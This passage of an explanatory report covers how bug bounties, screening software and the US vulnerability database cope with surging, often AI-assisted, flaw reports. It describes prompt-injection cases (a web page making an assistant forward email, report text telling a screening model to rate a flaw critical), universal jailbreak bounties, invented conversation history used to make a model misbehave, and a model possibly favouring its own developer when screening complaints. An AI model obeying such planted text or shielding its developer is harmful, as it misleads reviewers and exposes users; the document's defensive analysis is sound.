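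Some bounty platforms for cryptocurrency software take deposits, but there is little public evidence on how many genuine reports they lose as a result. The case for deposits therefore rests mostly on arithmetic like this, which is least favourable when rewards are large or reporters are volunteers.

### Reputation and limits on newcomers

A reputation system penalizes bad reports without charging anyone, because a poor record reduces access to future rewards. Bugcrowd uses people's history to decide which tiers of work they can access, and can filter submissions for its clients the same way. McGregor and colleagues noticed that this motivated participants at DEF CON and recommend a similar system for AI flaws.

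Their own example shows a danger in that advice. The judges rejected the security engineer's early reports, and a platform that had reduced his access after the first few might have lost the systematic findings that followed. People who are good at finding software bugs can be beginners at reporting AI flaws, and a nurse who notices that a chatbot gives dangerous dosing advice has no bug-hunting record.

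The effect of scoring reporters also depends on which reports count as valid. Suppose a platform requires half of each person's reports to be valid. The average sender to curl in 2026 would fail if only vulnerabilities counted (15% valid) but pass if ordinary bugs counted too (58%). Under the stricter rule, careful researchers would learn to withhold warnings they were unsure about.

People can escape a bad record or a ban by opening a new account, so a reputation system needs to limit what new accounts can do. After curl ended its bounty, Stenberg wanted a reporting system that could limit how often people submit and set a minimum account age. HackerOne has offered a setting that restricts people without a good enough record to a few trial reports.

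Limiting the number of reports per account is less restrictive than requiring an old account, because someone with a new account can still report an urgent flaw. It also makes submitting reports in bulk much less profitable. With a $500 reward and a $1 cost per report, a report with a 0.5% chance of acceptance earns $1.50 on average. A thousand such reports would earn $1,500, but an account limited to three a month would earn $4.50 a month. The limit fails if one person can cheaply run hundreds of accounts.

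curl's maintainers already use a limit of this kind for proposed code changes, known as pull requests. After a steep rise in AI-assisted ones, they reduced the number that any contributor may have open at once to two, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. The rule applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI, so nobody has to decide who wrote what.

For flaw reports, a limit on open submissions would mainly hold back honest people who find many flaws at once. Anthropic's scanner had 45 findings for curl, and submitting them all under a limit of two open reports would have taken weeks or months. The sender would have a reason to start with the most serious, which would help reviewers, but the rest would stay unfixed in the meantime. An exemption for urgent reports would reduce that risk if people who misused it lost access to it.

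### Working with chosen researchers

Recipients can go further and invite only people they trust. curl has no invitation-only programme, but it has benefited from a close relationship with the security company Aisle. Aisle's engineers used AI tools to find flaws that led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities, more than any other person or group has found. They also contributed several dozen code changes. Stenberg credits the company's skilled staff as well as its tools, and describes the experience as entirely positive.

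Trusted researchers still create work for the recipient, as happened with the 45 claims from Anthropic. An invitation-only programme also excludes everyone the organiser hasn't thought of, including ordinary users who notice unexpected failures. It therefore works best as an addition to an open channel.

An unpaid open channel costs recipients less and attracts fewer people who are only hoping for money. It is most likely to lose independent professionals who live on bounties, and anyone who would need weeks to prove a flaw. This doesn't seem to have hurt curl much, since its maintainers had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities by November 2026. However, many of those were found by companies that wanted to test or promote their AI tools. An AI developer can't count on the same help with failures that attract less publicity, such as bad advice in a rarely used language.

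### What AI developers pay for

Google launched a dedicated bounty for its AI products in October 2025, with rewards of up to $20,000. It covers security flaws and ways of abusing the products, but excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Researchers had already earned more than $430,000 for reports about Google's AI products. The company's Chrome bounty now also has reward categories for problems in AI features, according to Google's (2026) review of the previous year.

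The exclusions protect reviewers from mass-produced submissions like those the DEF CON judges faced. They also give researchers no financial reason to look for some of the failures most typical of language models.

OpenAI runs a security bounty through Bugcrowd and raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025. OpenAI has since added a bounty for abuse and safety risks, SecurityWeek reported. In 2025, it also offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many different requests) to get past its biological safeguards on ten set questions. OpenAI chose participants by invitation and application.

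Anthropic takes vulnerability reports through HackerOne. In May 2025, it used the same platform for an invitation-only bounty that paid up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks against a new version of its safeguards.

Requiring a universal jailbreak has much the same effect as DEF CON's $500 level, because one lucky prompt isn't enough. Using a fixed set of questions also makes claims quick to check. Restricting the program to invited reporters limits spam, which a deposit can't do at this level of reward.

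An uninvited person who discovers a universal jailbreak can't claim the prize, and may publish the jailbreak instead. Developers could reduce this risk by letting anyone submit a few reports, paying small awards for the first good ones, and inviting those reporters to join the larger programmes. They could also promise the full reward to an uninvited person whose finding meets the same standard. This would attract some speculative reports, but limiting each newcomer to one open claim and using a fixed set of test questions would make most of them easy to reject.

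## Reproducing and screening reports with automated tools

Software can run a fixed set of test questions without a reviewer, and it can do part of the checking for many other reports. Elastic, which makes search and security software, built a system to help assess the growing number of reports to its bug bounty. More than 1,390 arrived in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to assess a typical one. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* explains that Anthropic's Claude now analyses reports for about $2 each, and a person makes the final decision.

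### How a screening line works

Suppose someone reports that an AI assistant obeys instructions hidden in web pages. When a user asks it to summarise a certain page, it forwards the user's latest email to a stranger. An automated screening line could handle the report in six steps:

1. The software checks that the report includes the assistant's version, the web page, the user's request and the number of attempts. It asks the reporter for anything missing.
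2. It checks whether the product and the kind of flaw are in scope.
3. It looks for the same flaw among earlier reports and attaches any close match.
4. It reruns the attack in an isolated environment, on a copy of the assistant with a dummy email account.
5. It proposes a provisional severity.
6. It gives a person the original report, the results and the reasons for its recommendation.

Elastic's system reruns only the more promising reports, so it proposes a severity before any rerun. It recommends rejecting about 70% of reports on the text alone. The system then challenges its initial conclusion with a second analysis that starts without access to the first. If the two analyses reach fundamentally different conclusions, the report goes straight to a person. In Elastic's tests, the second analysis caught mistakes in about 15% of cases.

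The system that reruns reports also needs protection, since a reporter's "steps to reproduce" may be an attack. Elastic runs them in a container with no internet access, on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.

### Why a rerun is stronger evidence than the text

Rerunning a reported attack tests the claim directly, however well or badly the report is written. For example, if a report says that a web page can make an assistant forward an email, a rerun on a copy of the assistant shows whether it does. Good writing used to be a useful clue that a report was sound, because it often went with careful analysis. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026) argues that because anyone can now generate a report that follows the conventions, the hard part is deciding whether a well-structured report describes a real vulnerability.

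Elastic's experience shows that reading a report is often not enough to tell whether it is valid. Reruns confirmed only about half of the reports that its system had flagged as worth rerunning. Many of the others came from people who had tested an old version, or described software that was working as intended in the reporter's configuration. Each rerun cost between $0.80 and $4.90.

The recipient has to look for an effect that the sender can't fake, because a submitted script can print "attack successful" without attacking anything. One solution is to put a random code in a file that only a successful attack could read, then look for that code in the script's output. In the email example, the software should check whether the dummy account sent a message.

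Failing to reproduce a reported flaw proves much less than succeeding. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) tested the three best of 20 AI agents on 80 known vulnerabilities. They handled simple flaws in software libraries well, but consistently failed when they had to assemble several components or log in. All 80 vulnerabilities were real, so a recipient who rejected every report the agents couldn't reproduce would have lost genuine ones. Newer agents are probably better at this, but many reports leave out necessary details. According to *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026), these omissions make reproduction difficult even for professional security teams.

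Automated reruns can also help reporters who can't write attack code. The system in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification* (2025) reproduced some published vulnerabilities from written descriptions, even when no public demonstration existed.

### Why detecting AI authorship is a poor substitute

Some recipients would like to discard anything a language model wrote. *Triaging the AI Horde* (Adventures in Nodeland, 2026) describes a maintainer who receives 20 to 40 security reports a week, almost all of them now AI-written. Even an excellent detector would be useless there, because it would flag almost every report.

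Suppose 950 of 1,000 reports are AI-written, and 15% are genuine regardless of who wrote them. Filtering with a detector that flags 95% of the AI-written reports and 5% of the others would remove 905 reports, including 136 genuine ones. Of the 95 left to read, 14 would be genuine, which is still 15% and about the same result as deleting 90% of the reports at random.

Knowing whether AI wrote a submission can help in judging it, as Liu and colleagues found with bug reproducers. However, maintainers rejected fewer than a quarter of the AI-generated reproducers, so banning them would have discarded about three others for each rejected one. A ban on AI-written reports would also penalize honest people who use AI to translate their reports, while a dishonest sender could reword the text until an AI detector missed it.

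### How accurately models screen reports

Elastic says its system agreed with its staff on 85% of 764 past reports. The company tuned the system's rules on all of its more than 3,300 past reports, which probably included those 764, so agreement may be lower on new reports. It has not yet published results from live use.

An agreement rate also doesn't measure how many genuine reports a system rejects, but Elastic's other figures allow a rough estimate. On a sample of 300 reports, the system reached 84% agreement, and staff had accepted 68% of the reports it marked for acceptance. If it rejected 70% of the sample, as it does with reports in general, it would pass 300 of every 1,000 reports, and 96 of those would be bad. It would make 160 mistakes per 1,000 reports, so the other 64 must be genuine reports it rejected, or about 24% of the 268 genuine ones. The estimate falls to about 11% if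 the system rejected only 60% of the sample.

Zheng and colleagues tried to correct GPT-5's tendency to accept bad reports by giving it more context. They tested this on reports of information disclosure, in which a system reveals data it shouldn't. A list of the products in scope lowered GPT-5's agreement with reviewers from 78% to 70%. Examples of similar past reports, with the reasons reviewers had rejected the invalid ones, raised it to 89%. They also trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on past decisions about all kinds of reports.

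| Study | Screening model | Agreement with reviewers | Bad reports rejected | Genuine reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic (vendor's own figures) | Claude with company rules, 300-report sample | 84% | 87% (estimate) | 24% (estimate) |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5, all kinds of report | 82% | 28% | 9% |
| Zheng and colleagues | RoBERTa, all kinds of report | 88% | 43% | 4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5, information disclosure only | 78% | 29% | 13% |
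| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-5 with past examples, information disclosure only | 89% | 86% | 11% |

If only 5% of reports were genuine, GPT-5 with past reports as examples would leave reviewers about 180 of every 1,000 to read and wrongly screen out five or six of the 50 genuine ones. It may do worse on new kinds of flaw, because it relies on finding similar old reports. In the researchers' illustration, the helpful example was a report that the new one had cited.

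All these figures depend on the reviewers' decisions being correct, but reviewers aren't consistent. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of very similar reports with different outcomes. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better outcome in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. Screening software should therefore not be given the reporter's name or reputation, or it may learn the same leniency toward reporters with high reputations.

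Models are much less reliable at judging severity. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, asked eight models to score 240 reports on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard scale from 0 to 10. The best result from prompting alone put 49.6% of reports in the correct band, while always answering "medium" would have been right 39% of the time. Every model scored at least 45% of the reports too high, often because it treated what an attacker "could" do as something the report had shown. Most of the models were old by late 2026, but a newer one that the researchers tried made the same mistake, inferring an account takeover that the reporter had never claimed. Some models also rated each part of a flaw but miscalculated the total score, a calculation that ordinary code can do without error.

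Hospitals face a similar task when they decide which incidents the law requires them to report. *PSEBench* (Han, Young and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 5,074 invented incidents based on Minnesota's rules. The most accurate, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 95% of the time. Models had more trouble recognising when the rules were ambiguous. GPT-5 was right on 90% of all cases but scored only 13 out of 100 at spotting ambiguous ones, while the best model scored 80. This score counts both misses and false alarms. A screening model can therefore be accurate overall and still give a firm answer when it should ask a person.

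The evidence from drug safety also favours human supervision. The MHRA, the UK's medicines regulator, introduced AI to manage large volumes of side-effect reports during the COVID-19 pandemic, but there are few published accuracy figures for regulators' own tools. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies, most of which used past data or artificial tests. One system that searched hospital records only for blood clots in the lungs found between 87.5% and 100% of cases, depending on the test. Models that looked for dangerous drug combinations often raised false alarms, which gave experts more to check. The review concludes that the evidence supports using models to help sort reports, but not letting them make drug safety decisions on their own.

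Most claims about time saved come from vendors. Anthropic's *HackerOne's Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* is one example, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that users of HackerOne's AI agents saved up to 40 hours or more a month. Neither figure is much use without the number of genuine reports lost, because a system can also save time by rejecting genuine reports.

### Hidden instructions and forged logs

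A report can contain text aimed at the screening model, such as an instruction to rate the flaw as critical. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, because anyone who can submit a report can try it. Elastic's main defence is to limit what the model can do if it is misled. The model can't send messages or pay rewards, and it has no access to the password for Elastic's HackerOne account. Separate software posts the model's analysis as an internal comment for staff to read.

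Elastic also fixes the model's rules in advance, so a series of misleading reports can't gradually change them. The company plans to feed its staff's decisions back into the system, which would weaken this protection unless someone checks the data first.

These defences limit the damage, but a hidden instruction could still produce a wrong recommendation. An AI developer can't reject every report that contains instructions to a model, because a genuine report of prompt injection has to include the instructions that caused the failure. The developer could collect them in a separate field of the form and send them only to the copy under test. The output might still contain them when another model judges the result, so a simple program should judge it instead where possible, for example by checking whether the dummy account sent an email.

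Forged logs matter less when the recipient can reproduce the reported flaw, because the recipient then has its own logs. Past incidents are harder to verify. The developer's records can confirm that a conversation took place but may not show what an AI agent did on a customer's own computers, so a person has to investigate.

### Flaws that a rerun can miss

OpenAI's (2026) safety bounty, launched in March, requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. This rule excludes lucky single successes, but it also excludes an attack that works 10% of the time. If 10,000 people's agents visited a page containing such an attack, it would hijack about 1,000 of them. Rerunning an attack only a few times can also lead to rejecting one that meets the rule. An attack that works 60% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding fewer than five times in ten attempts. With 100 attempts, the chance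 of it succeeding less than half the time is under 2%.

Flaws that appear late in a long conversation are difficult to reproduce. If the software sends the user's messages again, the model will answer differently, and the user's later messages may no longer make sense. The software can instead load the whole recorded conversation and regenerate only the last answer. Repeating this 100 times for a conversation with 100 answers takes 100 new answers, compared with 10,000 for full replays. However, a dishonest reporter could invent earlier answers in which the model agreed to misbehave, which might lead it to misbehave in the new answer, so the developer should first check the conversation against its own records.

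Hosted models may also have changed since the report. A developer can test the older version if it has kept the model and its hidden instructions and safety filters. A bounty platform or coordinator usually has access only to the current version. If it can't reproduce the flaw there, it should record the flaw as "not reproduced on the current version" and leave the report open until the developer has tested the older one.

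Rerunning a model once cannot show whether it discriminates. Suppose a model recommends 50% of one group's job applications for interview and 45% of another's, although the applications are equally good. A simple comparison would need about 1,560 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Screening software should therefore not close a discrimination report just because one rerun looked normal.

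### When a developer's model screens complaints about the developer

HackerOne handles Anthropic's vulnerability reports. It also names Anthropic as one of two companies that process data for its AI features (HackerOne, 2026), so Claude could be screening reports about itself.

Using a model to screen reports about its own outputs could cause false rejections even if everyone involved is honest. If the model's training left it unable to detect bias in an answer, it may fail to flag the same answer in a report. A developer that configures its own screening model can also exclude embarrassing kinds of complaint without outsiders noticing.

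There seems to be no published test of how much this matters. A simple one would swap the company names in a set of reports and check whether the model rejects more of them when they name its own developer. This would detect favouritism, but not failures that the model can't recognise whichever company is named. To find those, another company's model could screen the same reports, and a person could read any that the two models disagree on.

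### What to automate and what to leave to people

Software can take the steps that are easy to undo. It can request missing details, attach possible duplicates, start a rerun, calculate a severity score from a person's ratings, and alert a reviewer when a rerun succeeds. A mistake in any of these steps wastes a little computing time or sends an unnecessary email.

Rejection is harder to undo, because the reporter may give up. The models in the table rejected between 4% and about 24% of genuine reports, which is too many to let software close reports without human review. People should also decide whether a reproduced behaviour breaks a policy, how severe it is, and what to do about a serious claim that the software couldn't reproduce.

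Screening software still saves a lot of time when people make the final decision on rejections. Reviewing 1,000 reports at 45 minutes each takes 750 hours. If the software recommends rejecting 700 of them, and reviewers spend five minutes on each of those and 45 on each of the others, they need about 283 hours.

Elastic argues that because a person reviews every report, the system's accuracy affects efficiency, not safety. That is too optimistic if the person has only five minutes and starts with the software's recommendation. Elastic found that people and models most often go wrong by adopting the report's framing, and a confident AI analysis could influence a reviewer in the same way. Reviewers should see the reporter's claim and the rerun results first, and the recommendation only after they have formed a view.

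## Ordering the queue when reports exceed capacity

After screening, a team may still have more credible reports than it can handle. It then has to decide which to take first and which to leave waiting, perhaps permanently. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) made that decision publicly in April 2026, after two years of falling behind.

### How a vulnerability reaches the NVD

Suppose a researcher finds a vulnerability in a medical records program. The entry goes through five steps, most of which appear in NIST's *Vulnerability Status*:

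1. The researcher reports the vulnerability to a numbering authority, often the program's vendor, which can issue a CVE identifier.
2. The authority reserves an identifier but keeps the details private.
3. When it is ready, the authority fills in the record and publishes it.
4. The NVD imports the published record.
5. NVD analysts "enrich" the record. They add a severity score, the type of weakness, labels for the reference links and the standard names of the affected products.

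The standard names let a hospital's security software compare the record with a list of installed programs. Without those names, the software may not warn the hospital of a problem.

Many organisations can publish records, but NIST's analysts have to do all the enrichment.

### How NIST fell behind

The NVD backlog began in early 2024. Bos (2026), in *Two Months In*, blames staffing problems and delays in renewing a contract, while Security Boulevard's *NIST Struggles with NVD Backlog as 93% of Flaws Remain Unanalyzed* (2024) points to funding cuts. By May 2024, more than 93% of the newly added vulnerabilities were still unanalyzed.

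NIST then sped up, enriching nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, according to NIST (2026). But submissions had risen 263% since 2020. Numbering authorities published about 48,000 entries in 2025, so NIST still fell about 6,000 further behind. In the first three months of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than in the same months of 2025. NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that April that "this is just something we can't keep up with," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

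Since 15 April 2026, NIST has given priority to three classes of vulnerability, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* lists in full:

- those in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of vulnerabilities that attackers have used, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes operating systems, web browsers, and programs for identity management, remote access and backup

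NIST aims to enrich entries in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog within one business day. It still lists all other vulnerabilities but marks them "Not Scheduled". It gave the same label to its entire backlog from before 1 March 2026, which contained no KEV entries, and may return to that backlog "as resources allow". Anyone can ask NIST by email to enrich a particular entry, but NIST has not promised to answer by any deadline.

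Bos found that in the first two months, numbering authorities published 13,441 entries, of which 8,342 (62%) fell into the priority classes. NIST analysed 6,759 of those and left 1,583 waiting, about 12 days' worth of priority arrivals. Bos's company sells enrichment, so it benefits from bad news about the NVD, but these are simple counts. They suggest that NIST was working at about the same pace as in 2025 and that its priority classes were still too broad for that pace.

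### What the priority classes leave out

A priority rule can also filter out reports that matter. In the two months Bos studied, NIST left 5,099 entries unscheduled. If attackers eventually exploit 1.4% of them, the share for all vulnerabilities in 2026, NIST will have skipped about 70 that mattered, or one for every 70 or so analyses it avoided. The true number is probably lower, because the classes favour widely used software and an exploited vulnerability can still move into the top class later.

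That rescue depends on CISA noticing the attacks. On 8 November 2026, the security company VulnCheck issued CVE identifiers for a batch of vulnerabilities in OpenEMR, a medical records program that about 100,000 providers use. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of them within 24 hours. Decoy systems that VulnCheck set up in seven countries recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, but by 4 December CISA's catalogue still contained no OpenEMR vulnerability. Other exploited vulnerabilities can't enter NIST's top class because they have no CVE identifier. *NVD gives up* (Jericho, 2026) puts their number at more than 800.

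Just Security objects that schools, hospitals, small businesses and local governments often can't buy the missing details elsewhere, and that vendors, insurers and researchers lose a shared point of reference. Securin's *Enrichment was the smaller gap* complains that NIST defines two of its classes by policy rather than by a list of products, so nobody can predict which future vulnerabilities will qualify. Securin sells such data too, but its complaint is fair, because a hospital that knew its software was outside the classes could at least plan to check it another way.

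### 100,000 vulnerabilities in a year

The volume has since grown far beyond what NIST faced in April. Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Another tracker, Zero Day Clock, counted 57,883 in the first eight months. If the two counts are comparable, about 42,000 entries arrived in the next ten or eleven weeks, as many as NIST enriched in all of 2025. If 62% of entries still qualify for priority, NIST would have received about 62,000 priority entries by mid-November.

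A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that numbering authorities have been clearing their backlogs and that many open-source projects are getting close attention for the first time.

By VulnCheck's count, attackers have exploited 1,363 of the year's vulnerabilities, or about 1.4%. The share has stayed stable, so the number of exploited vulnerabilities has risen with the total. Zero Day Clock does not calculate such a percentage, since published entries have increased partly because more organisations can now issue identifiers, which has nothing to do with attacks. The 1.4% therefore gives a rough idea of how few vulnerabilities are urgent, but it is a poor measure of whether software is becoming safer.

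Nobody knows in advance which 1,363 vulnerabilities attackers will use, though an analyst who did could ignore nearly all the others. Analysts also have less time to find out, because the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. CISA's catalogue is much smaller than VulnCheck's. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to it in 2026 up to 27 November.

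### Why queues grow suddenly

A team can seem to cope for months and then fall badly behind after a small increase in reports. The simplest model of a queue shows why. Reports arrive at random, and a team reviews them one at a time in the order they came. Some reviews are quick and others slow. If the team can complete *μ* reports a week on average and *λ* arrive, the mean time from arrival to completion, in weeks, is

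1/(*μ* − *λ*), as long as *λ* is less than *μ*.

The table applies this to a team that can complete 100 reports in a 40-hour week.

| Arrivals per week | Reports waiting or under review, on average | Mean time to completion |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.02 week (48 working minutes) |
| 90 | 9 | 0.1 week (4 working hours) |
| 95 | 19 | 0.2 week (8 working hours) |
| 99 | 99 | 1 week |
| 120 | Grows by 20 a week | Keeps rising |

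Going from 90 to 99 arrivals adds 10% to the work but makes the average report take ten times as long to clear. The team loses time whenever the queue is empty, and with almost no spare capacity it recovers slowly from each busy spell. At 120 arrivals the backlog keeps growing, by about 1,040 reports a year, so a report that arrives after one year waits more than ten weeks, however urgent it is.

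A filter's value therefore depends on how busy the team is. If 99 reports arrive each week, removing nine worthless ones cuts the mean time from a week to four hours. If 120 arrive, the backlog still grows by 11 a week after the same nine are removed. Stopping that growth would take a much stricter filter, which usually loses more genuine reports.

### A separate lane for urgent reports

Suppose that 10 of the 120 weekly reports are urgent, and reviewers interrupt their other work when one arrives. The other reports, even a backlog of thousands, don't affect how long the urgent ones take, so the formula applies with *λ* = 10. The mean time for an urgent report is 1/90 of a week, or about 27 working minutes.

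With the lane, the backlog still grows by 20 reports a week because the team has time for only 90 of the 110 ordinary reports, but it now consists entirely of reports for which delay is less harmful.

If senders decide what counts as urgent, however, the lane soon fills up, because claiming urgency has no downside for them and puts them ahead of everyone in the ordinary queue. At curl, people labelled every report critical. The lane can handle some false claims. An urgent report takes an hour on average when the lane receives 60 reports a week, four hours at 90, and a week at 99. If all 120 senders claim urgency, the lane is no different from the old queue.

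The recipient should therefore decide which reports get priority, after a quick look at the evidence. Checking 120 claims a week for two minutes each would take four hours, about as long as ten full reviews. That is a lot of time for a team already behind, so the form should ask for a specific detail, such as the time of an attack or the session in which the harm occurred, and software can send claims without it to the ordinary queue. A genuine report sent there by mistake is delayed but not discarded.

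### Letting vendors score their own vulnerabilities

Delegating part of the work also shortens a queue. The CVE system already delegates numbering, and in April NIST delegated most of the scoring too. If a numbering authority has scored a vulnerability, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score. Only 2,645 of the 13,441 entries in the two months Bos examined received a NIST score.

Vendors know their products and can often judge a fault faster than an outside analyst. Spreading the work also makes the system less fragile. In 2025, the CVE programme nearly collapsed when its federal funding contract was about to expire. Nuno Rodrigues Carvalho of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, told Help Net Security that such an important service should not depend on a single potential point of failure.

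But a vendor also has a reason to make its own faults look minor. An expert quoted in SecureWorld's *The NVD Course Correction* warns that a vendor might play down a vulnerability for public relations, and regrets losing NIST as a neutral judge. Numbering authorities can also err in the other direction. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel team, which published the third-highest number of CVE entries in 2025, assigns CVE numbers to ordinary bugs because "any bug could be a security bug". This protects users from understated faults but gives everyone downstream more entries to read.

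It is hard to tell how often vendors understate severity, because the people who find vulnerabilities tend to overstate it. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites an analysis in which Anthropic's Claude rated 91.5% of its findings high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers could be understating severity to defend their work. However, outside security firms checked 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical and confirmed that rating for only 62.4%, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most of the gap may therefore come from Claude overstating severity.

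An AI developer that scores reports about its own models has the same conflict of interest. One safeguard is to record the reporter's and developer's scores separately. Anthropic's public ledger of findings does this, with separate ratings from Claude, the outside firm and the maintainer. A neutral reviewer could then look only at the largest disagreements. If the two scores differed widely in 100 of 1,000 reports, the reviewer would do a tenth of the work of rescoring them all. This would miss flaws that both sides underrated. Reporters might also inflate their scores to force a review, so the reviewer should track whose scores prove accurate.

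### When accurate reports outrun repair

Anthropic's ledger also shows what happens after the reports have been confirmed as real. Six outside security firms check some of the vulnerabilities that the company's models find in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 6,376 |
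| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they checked, but maintainers had fixed only about 12% of the vulnerabilities reported to them.

VulnCheck draws a harsher conclusion in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September, while the ledger grew by nearly 12,000 findings. Cornelißen attributes the difference between this count and the larger figure of 629 to VulnCheck counting only entries marked "fixed" in the ledger. The larger figure also includes fixes that maintainers released without answering the report, so it is the better measure of repair.

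Even 12% may make the maintainers look slower than they are, because many reports are recent. The confirmation rate overstates how useful the reports are, because it includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

Finding vulnerabilities has become much easier than fixing them. On one academic benchmark, language models found under 20% of vulnerabilities at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In May, the serious bugs that Anthropic's model found took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Companies can move faster when repairing their own code, and Anthropic's customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks.

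If senders submit reports more slowly, the queue stays with them and they can send the worst flaws first. But while a report waits, other people with similar tools may find the same flaw. Anthropic says this is happening more often, and has cut the time it gives maintainers before it publishes. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives maintainers 30 days for high and critical vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, down from 90, for reports sent from January 2027. The limit for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using remains seven days.

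Short deadlines don't increase the number of flaws a project can fix. If it can fix five a month and receives ten serious ones, it will miss half the deadlines, and details of the unfixed flaws will be public while attackers can still exploit them. Anthropic has said it will agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings, and will include a patch where possible. This is a sensible condition for anyone who reports in bulk.

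AI reporting schemes could also copy the ledger's use of hashes. Before Anthropic tells a maintainer about a finding, it publishes a hash, a short code computed from the details that doesn't reveal them. Anthropic can later use the hash to prove that it had those details on that date. A researcher who could register a hash would have less reason to rush a half-checked report to a developer to be first.

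A developer with a growing list of confirmed, unfixed flaws gains little by reviewing reports faster. It should move people from review to repair, and look for temporary measures such as blocking a tool or switching off a feature.

### Priority classes for AI reports

NIST sorts mostly by product, which suits a database covering everyone's software. An AI developer with a few products needs to sort by what each flaw can do. CISA's June 2026 directive on security updates is a closer model. According to Cornelißen, it requires federal agencies to consider whether a system is reachable from the internet, whether the vulnerability is in the KEV catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst cases, agencies must fix the vulnerability within three days and check whether someone has already broken in.

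Four similar questions would work for AI reports:

- **Severity:** How bad is the worst harm that the evidence supports? Reviewers should ignore harms that the reporter only imagines.
- **Reach:** How many people are likely to encounter the flaw?
- **Reversibility:** Could the people affected undo the harm? A shop can refund a wrong charge, but nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.
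- **Active exploitation:** Is someone already using the flaw, or is it already harming people?

Reporters rarely know how many people a flaw affects, but developers can estimate it. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a week, one in 1,000 concerns medicine doses, and 2% of those contain a dangerous error. About 20 people a week then receive dangerous advice.

The proposed table below uses the answers to assign each report a class. "Wide" means the flaw reaches many people or does irreversible harm, and "narrow" means it does neither.

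| Severity | Narrow, not yet active | Wide, not yet active | Narrow, active | Wide, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Minor | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Reviewers would look at class 1 reports within hours, class 2 within three days and class 3 within 30 days. They would record class 4 reports without scheduling a review. A report that an agent is deleting customers' only copies of their files belongs in class 1. If a tester shows that a web page can make an assistant forward private emails, but nobody has done it to a real user, the report belongs in class 2. A report of a single invented book title belongs in class 4.

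A table is safer than adding up points for each answer, because with points a trivial error that millions of people see could outrank a rare one that kills someone. In the table, a severe flaw never ranks below class 2, even if it seems to affect few people.

The classes also have to fit the team's capacity, which NIST's did not. Suppose 120 reports arrive each week, with 5 in class 1, 25 in class 2, 50 in class 3 and 40 in class 4. If a team that can review 100 a week leaves class 4 unreviewed, it has only 80 to schedule. If it always takes the highest class first, the simple model gives mean times of 25 minutes for class 1, 36 minutes for class 2 and just under three hours for class 3, all in working time. The tradeoff is that about 2,080 class 4 reports a year go unreviewed.

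If arrivals doubled in the same proportions, classes 1 and 2 would still take little more than an hour, but the class 3 backlog would grow by 60 reports a week. The team would have to hire reviewers or move part of class 3 into class 4. Moving reports openly, as NIST did with its "Not Scheduled" label, is better than leaving them marked "under review" for a year, because reporters know the status of their reports and can ask for a second look.

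### Replacing the list of exploited vulnerabilities

AI developers have no equivalent of CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue where they can check which flaws attackers are exploiting. A KEV entry refers to a numbered vulnerability in a named product, but many AI flaws have no number, the affected model may change without notice, and an attack can look like an ordinary conversation.

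A shared list of active AI flaws could draw on several kinds of evidence:

- developers' searches of their own logs for the reported prompt or behaviour
- confirmed incident reports from regulators, companies and public databases
- evidence from victims, such as an email that an assistant sent without permission
- decoys like VulnCheck's, for example an AI agent with a dummy email account that browses suspicious web pages

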